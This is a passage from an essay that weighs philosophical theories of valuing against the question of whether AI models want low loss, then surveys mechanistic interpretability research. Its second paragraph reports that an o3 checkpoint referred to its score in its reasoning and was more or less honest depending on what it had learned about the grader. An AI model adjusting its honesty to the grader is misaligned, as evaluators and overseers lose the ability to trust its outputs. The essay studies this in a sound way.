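Most of these theories support the remark, at least for a simple model that predicts text. Such a model never chooses between a higher and a lower loss, so a revealed preference theorist has no pattern of choices to describe. The training software calculates the loss outside the model, so a mentalist has no particular reason to expect a state inside it that represents low loss as desirable. An interpretationist would ask whether a desire for low loss helps to explain what the model does after training, and it usually doesn't. On a reward theory, dopamine is part of the mechanism by which a brain treats food or company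 as rewarding, but it doesn't follow that the person wants dopamine itself.

But the remark is not true of every model. The late o3 checkpoint mentioned its score in its reasoning, and the experiment with contrasting beliefs showed that its honesty changed with what it had learned about the grader. A mentalist or an interpretationist could well say that this model wanted a high score, though perhaps only as a means.

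The remark also doesn't support the commenter's broader doubt about whether anything "really" values anything. Even if a gardener's brain doesn't value dopamine, she can still value her harvest, and dopamine may be part of how she does so. The lack of an agreed mathematical definition doesn't show that there is nothing to define, either. The theories disagree about what valuing is, but all four would let us say that the coffee drinker cares about the taste and not the cups.

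### Looking inside a model

Mentalists would like to settle such questions by examining inner states. This is partly possible with AI models, because researchers can read and change every number inside them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what those numbers mean, which is the difficult part. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that researchers first hoped to find one neuron per concept, and in 2023 found that combinations of neurons worked better. Over the next two years, different teams' maps of the same model turned out to disagree. A combination that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

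More recent results are better. *I Can See Everything* reports an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. The article describes this as an important advance but expresses doubt that it means researchers will soon understand models completely.

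In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains how his team shifted to picking tasks that bear on important safety problems in current models and that let researchers test whether their methods work.

Even a perfect map of a model's neurons would not by itself identify a desire. Neurons that stand for large harvests might be active because the model wants one, expects one or is just reading about one. Philosophers usually distinguish these states by what they do, so we could look for the state that functions as a desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that to do this, researchers need evidence from behaviour as well as interpretability tools. Someone who found one group of neurons for the taste of coffee and another for red cups would still have to alter each group in turn and see which drink the model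 ordered.
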